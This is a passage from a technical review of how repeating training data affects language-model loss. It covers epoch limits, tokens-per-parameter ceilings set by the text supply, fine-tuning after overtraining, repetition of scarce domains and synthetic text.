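The disagreement probably comes largely from how Qin and colleagues estimate the value of repeated tokens. They fit the Chinchilla law to one-epoch runs, then calculate how much repeated tokens must be worth to give each longer run's loss. They acknowledge that any error in the one-epoch law becomes an error in the estimated value of repetition. Their one-epoch fit has a typical error of about 4%, while replacing fresh text with four epochs changed the loss by at most 0.8% in the 134-million-parameter runs above.

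Chai and Xiong tested this explanation on their own runs. Value showed no consistent trend with tokens per parameter when they calculated it from a fitted law, but it rose when they used measured one-epoch losses. Where extra text barely changes the loss, a small error in the fitted law becomes a large error in the estimated amount of text.

Laws based on effective data can reduce the value of repeats to zero, but they can't predict a higher loss than one epoch on the same text would give. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, 21 of the 80 repeated runs with a matching one-epoch run ended with a higher loss than their match, and nearly all of the 21 had very little unique text per parameter. Fitting such a law to these runs can distort its predictions elsewhere.

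The additive form of the Chinchilla law may add to the problem. Sardana and colleagues found that, when fitted at ordinary token-to-parameter ratios, the law overestimates how much extra text helps heavily overtrained models. A small model trained on repeated text would then do worse than predicted, and the shortfall would be attributed to repetition even if the model would also have fallen short on fresh text. Nobody has shown how much of Qin and colleagues' result this explains.

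Differences in weight decay are a less likely explanation. Qin and colleagues tuned it up to 1.6 while Chai and Xiong used none, but Huang and colleagues also tuned it, and their direct comparisons show value rising with U/N. Qin and colleagues have good evidence that R* varies, since letting it change with text and model size cut the error on held-out runs from 0.028 to 0.020 in log loss. The direct comparisons are stronger evidence about which way it changes.

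Even if Qin and colleagues are right, repetition would raise the loss only modestly. For the model in the table, their law predicts a loss about 1.3% higher after four epochs than after training on 4 trillion fresh tokens. The three repeated epochs would still improve the model, but less than half as much as the same amount of fresh text.

Theory also suggests that larger datasets tolerate more repetition. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression, a much simpler model than a language model. They proved that the benefit available from reusing data grows with dataset size, logarithmically under one set of assumptions and as a power law under another. This supports the direction of the trend but can't be used to set an epoch limit for language models.

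### Beyond the measured range

Most experiments on repetition used far less unique text per parameter than developers of small models do:

| Study | U/N in repeated runs | Most epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues | 0.2 to 8 | 16 |
| Chai and Xiong, main runs | 0.3 to 150 | 16 |
| Chai and Xiong, 25-billion-token run | over 400 | 2 |
| Qin and colleagues, held-out test | up to about 160 | 64 |
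| Huang and colleagues | 12.5 to 400 | 4 |

Huang and colleagues directly compared four epochs with fresh text only up to 100 unique tokens per parameter, because the comparison requires another run on four times as much fresh text. The median model below 1 billion parameters in their survey would be well above that limit, at about 1,700 unique tokens per parameter, even if its developers had trained it for four epochs.

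Four epochs should be safe at such ratios, since the measured harm from repetition falls as unique text per parameter rises. The upper limit is much less certain. For a 1-billion-parameter model with 1 trillion unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues' simple penalty predicts the lowest loss at about 97 epochs, while their four-constant version predicts it at about 18. Both figures are extrapolations from formulas fitted at no more than 8 unique tokens per parameter. The four-constant version predicts that going from 4 to 18 epochs, which takes 4.5 times the training compute, lowers the loss by only about 0.007 nats.

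## How far the text supply lets tokens per parameter grow

The highest ratio of training tokens to parameters that a text supply allows is

D/N = U × R / N

where R is the largest number of epochs the developer will accept. Four is a cautious choice for a model with plenty of unique text per parameter. With 5 trillion good tokens, four epochs provide 20 trillion training tokens. That is 20,000 per parameter for a 1-billion-parameter model, 2,500 for an 8-billion one and about 290 for a 70-billion one. The same supply therefore restricts the smallest models last.

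### How much text exists

Five trillion tokens is close to what some developers use. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a main training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on one pass over this mix, which is about 850 tokens per parameter. FineWeb, an open collection of filtered web pages, has about 15 trillion tokens, according to Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024).

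The total stock is much larger. In a later revision of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They based this on the size of Google's index and the average amount of text per page. They then assumed that 10% to 40% of the text, once deduplicated, was good enough for training, and multiplied the result by up to five to allow for repeated epochs. Epoch AI's summary of the work, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, puts this "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

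Since the 300 trillion already includes repeats, multiplying it by four epochs would count them twice. Without repeats, the central estimate comes to roughly 50 to 200 trillion usable tokens. The ceilings on D/N are then:

| Supply | Training tokens (D) | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion unique tokens, four epochs | 20 trillion | 20,000 | 2,500 | 290 |
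| FineWeb, four epochs | 60 trillion | 60,000 | 7,500 | 860 |
| Effective web stock, repeats included | 300 trillion | 300,000 | 37,500 | 4,300 |

The typical models in Huang and colleagues' survey trained on 3 to 6 trillion tokens, well below even the lowest ceiling. Reaching Liquid AI's 28 trillion tokens in four epochs would require 7 trillion unique tokens.

The last row of the table depends heavily on what counts as good text. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used web collection, keeps only 2.4% of its raw pool (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*). If developers filtered the whole indexed web that strictly, about 12 trillion tokens would remain. Four epochs would then allow a 1-billion-parameter model about 49,000 tokens per parameter, a sixth of the figure in the table.

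Forecasts that developers will soon run out of text mostly concern very large models. Villalobos and colleagues expected training runs to use the full stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. They estimated that such a run would use about 400 trillion tokens, enough to train a model with 20 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Overtraining brings the date forward. With compute fixed, a developer who raises D/N fivefold also shrinks the model, so the text needed grows only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Epoch AI calculated that fivefold overtraining would move the date to 2027 and hundredfold overtraining to 2025.

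### When diminishing returns matter more

A developer may have more text available and still gain little from using it. Under the 2023 law of Muennighoff and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter model trained once on 1 trillion tokens has 0.349 nats of extra loss from its limited size and only 0.087 from its limited text. The law predicts these improvements:

| Change | Training compute | Reduction in loss (nats) |
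|---|---|---|
| Four epochs | 4 times | 0.032 |
| 4 trillion fresh tokens | 4 times | 0.034 |
| Sixteen epochs | 16 times | 0.049 |
| Unlimited epochs | No limit | 0.055 |
| Unlimited fresh text | No limit | 0.087 |
| Twice the parameters, one epoch | 2 times | 0.076 |

Doubling the parameters therefore helps more than any number of repeats, and nearly as much as an infinite supply of new text. It also doubles the compute needed to run the model, which the developer wanted to avoid. When a device fixes the model's size, more training is the only option left in the table.

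The law uses the same exponent for parameters and text, so the comparison depends only on unique tokens per parameter (U/N). Solving for the points where the gains are equal gives three thresholds:

| Doubling the parameters beats | When U/N is above | With 5 trillion unique tokens, for models below |
|---|---|---|
| Going from one epoch to four | 90 | 56 billion parameters |
| Unlimited epochs | 400 | 13 billion |
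| Unlimited fresh text | 1,500 | 3.3 billion |

With 5 trillion good tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model would gain more from training on them for four epochs than from doubling its size. For a 1-billion-parameter model, even unlimited text would help less than another billion parameters.

These figures extrapolate beyond the runs used to fit the law. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give almost the same results for the 1-billion-parameter model, with a gain of 0.054 nats from unlimited repetition and 0.076 from doubling the parameters. Under the competing estimates of R* from the 2023 runs, the gain from unlimited repetition ranges from 0.033 to 0.070 nats, still less than the gain from doubling the parameters. The actual gains from text may be smaller at such high ratios, as Sardana and colleagues found.

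### Fine-tuning after overtraining

Heavy overtraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune, or adapt with further training after the main run. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the longer-trained version scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on general benchmarks. The problem appeared above about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, far below the 20,000 that the text supply would allow. It did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, about 430 per parameter.

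Springer and colleagues attribute the problem to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their parameters. When they added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of small models, those trained on more tokens lost more of their ability. Eventually this damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute catastrophic overtraining mainly to the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from fine-tuning rose sharply just as the learning rate fell. They acknowledge that this evidence can't prove causation. The learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and still found that sensitivity grew with the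 number of tokens.

Changing the optimizer for the last part of training can reduce how much ability a model loses when it is later fine-tuned or compressed. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an optimizer that favors parameter values where small changes do little harm, using it for 50 billion tokens on a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion. Compared with the standard method, the model lost 31% less of its general ability when fine-tuned on mathematics and 40% less when compressed to four bits per parameter. The compression result is useful for small models, which often run on devices with little memory. The optimizer roughly doubles the computation for each training step, so using it only at the end keeps the total increase small.

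### Where text is scarce

For small models, the shortage is mainly in the best sources. Educating Silicon estimated that there were about 0.78 trillion tokens of public code and 1 trillion of academic articles. Some languages have far less text. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that about 100 million tokens of filtered web text were available in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. Four passes over that would give a 1-billion-parameter model 0.4 tokens per parameter.

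Overtraining dilutes scarce sources. If a developer has 100 billion tokens of mathematics and lengthens training from 2 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, the share of mathematics falls from 5% to 0.5% unless the developer repeats it. Developers therefore often repeat sources at different rates. Jha and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but less than one over its main web collection. A single pass over a whole mix, as with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, can still repeat text, because a mix can contain several copies of a document.

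Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, tested selective repetition in overtrained models, using more than 100 training tokens per parameter. In each run, unique text from one specialised source equalled 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the training budget. The model saw that text one to seven times, and fresh web text filled the rest. Loss on new text from the same source was lowest after:

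| Source | Best number of passes |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5–6 |
| Code | 4–5 |
| Wikipedia | 3–4 |
| Medical text | 3–4 |

The best number of repeats hardly depended on how much unique text the source had, and it rose slightly with model size. It was also higher when the learning rate stayed high for longer during training.

In these runs, each extra pass over a source also increased its share of training. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues fixed the share and compared repeated text with fresh text. Four passes over mathematics were nearly as good as four times as much fresh mathematics. Repeated Wikipedia text was slightly worse than fresh text at two passes and much worse beyond that. In a similar test, repeating mathematics barely changed the loss on news and scientific papers, so the harm from a few repeats seems to be limited to the repeated source.

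Sources with more predictable text, and so lower loss, tolerated more repeats. Chai and Xiong found roughly the opposite, with computer code overfitting soonest. They trained each model on a single source with little unique text per parameter, so their result may apply less to overtrained models trained on a mix of sources.

Very small sources can benefit from many more passes. In more than 2,000 runs, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed scarce text with plentiful web text and trained models on about 100 tokens per parameter. The best results came from as many as 15 to 20 passes over the scarce text. With 50 million tokens of German available, the best mixture was 9.5% German for a 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter one, or about 20 passes in both cases. Fresh text appears to limit overfitting,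 though not always. In Jha and colleagues' tests, mixing in fresh web text protected models from overfitting on repeated scientific papers but not on repeated code.

A repeat count chosen on a small model may be wrong for a larger one. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, kept the scarce source at 100 million tokens while increasing model size. When that source was mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes worked better than 8 at 50 million parameters, but worse by about 0.5 nats at 520 million. Li and colleagues found that the best repeat count rose slightly with model size because their scarce text grew with the model.

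Repeating text requires more caution with mixture-of-experts models, because all their parameters can overfit, including those that are inactive on a given token. Jha and colleagues found that performance began to degrade at four passes for models with 80 million active parameters, compared with eight for dense models of that size. A tokens-per-parameter ratio that counts only active parameters overstates the supply of unique text relative to the parameters that can overfit.

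### Repeat good text or add weaker text?

A developer can loosen the quality filter instead of repeating its best text. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of web text by quality score, which contained only 26 million tokens, with larger and weaker selections. Early in training, the top 5% gave the lowest loss on high-quality text, but the top 10% overtook it after about 5 billion tokens. By 30 billion tokens, loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. Repetition put the top 1% at a severe disadvantage, since the model would have seen it about 115 times by then even if it made up only a tenth of the training mix.

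In a similar comparison, Jha and colleagues found that training on unfiltered text once beat training on strictly filtered text 32 times, though they expect a moderate filter with some repetition to beat both. The case for a looser filter is strong when the alternative is dozens of repeats, but neither result justifies replacing a second or third pass over good text with poor text.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of training text, even when they tested the models only on natural-language tasks.

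### Repeating a small subset many times

Repeating a small part of the training text many times can harm the whole model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* reports experiments in which 90% of the training tokens were fresh and the other 10% came from a pool of repeated documents. The researchers kept that share fixed and varied the size of the pool, so a smaller pool meant more repeats.

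Loss rose most at an intermediate number of repeats. A 344-million-parameter model did worst when 4.5 million tokens were repeated about 155 times. At the Chinchilla ratio, its loss was then no better than that of a model trained without repeats on 67% of the compute. Across all the runs, the worst repeat count raised loss by 1.0% to 4.2%. Intermediate counts are likely worst because memorising a tiny pool of text takes little of the model's capacity, while a large pool repeated a few times is close to fresh text.

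The most harmful number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to model size, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters. Extending the fitted trend to 1 billion parameters gives about 50. The experiments went no higher than 80 tokens per parameter, but the most harmful number hardly changed with the length of training. Five passes over a large collection of mathematics are far below that number, but dozens of copies of a small set of favourite documents could come close to it.

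### Synthetic text

A developer can also enlarge U by having a language model write new text or rewrite existing documents. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, about 36.5 trillion a year. Sedova and colleagues cite work by Maini and colleagues showing that training on rephrased web pages can be an alternative to repeating the originals.

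The best evidence that synthetic data helps comes from subjects where a computer can check the output. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for solving geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples. The evidence for general text was mixed in 2024, and Epoch AI judged then that synthetic data reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. Models trained repeatedly on the output of other models can also produce increasingly uniform, unrealistic text, although mixing in human writing reduces the problem.

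Rewritten text also adds less to U than its full token count, because a new version of a document changes the wording but keeps most of the facts. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kazdan and colleagues, which found that documents with the same meaning can cause overfitting even when their wording differs. Ten rewrites of one page are therefore worth more than ten repeats of it but less than ten new pages.
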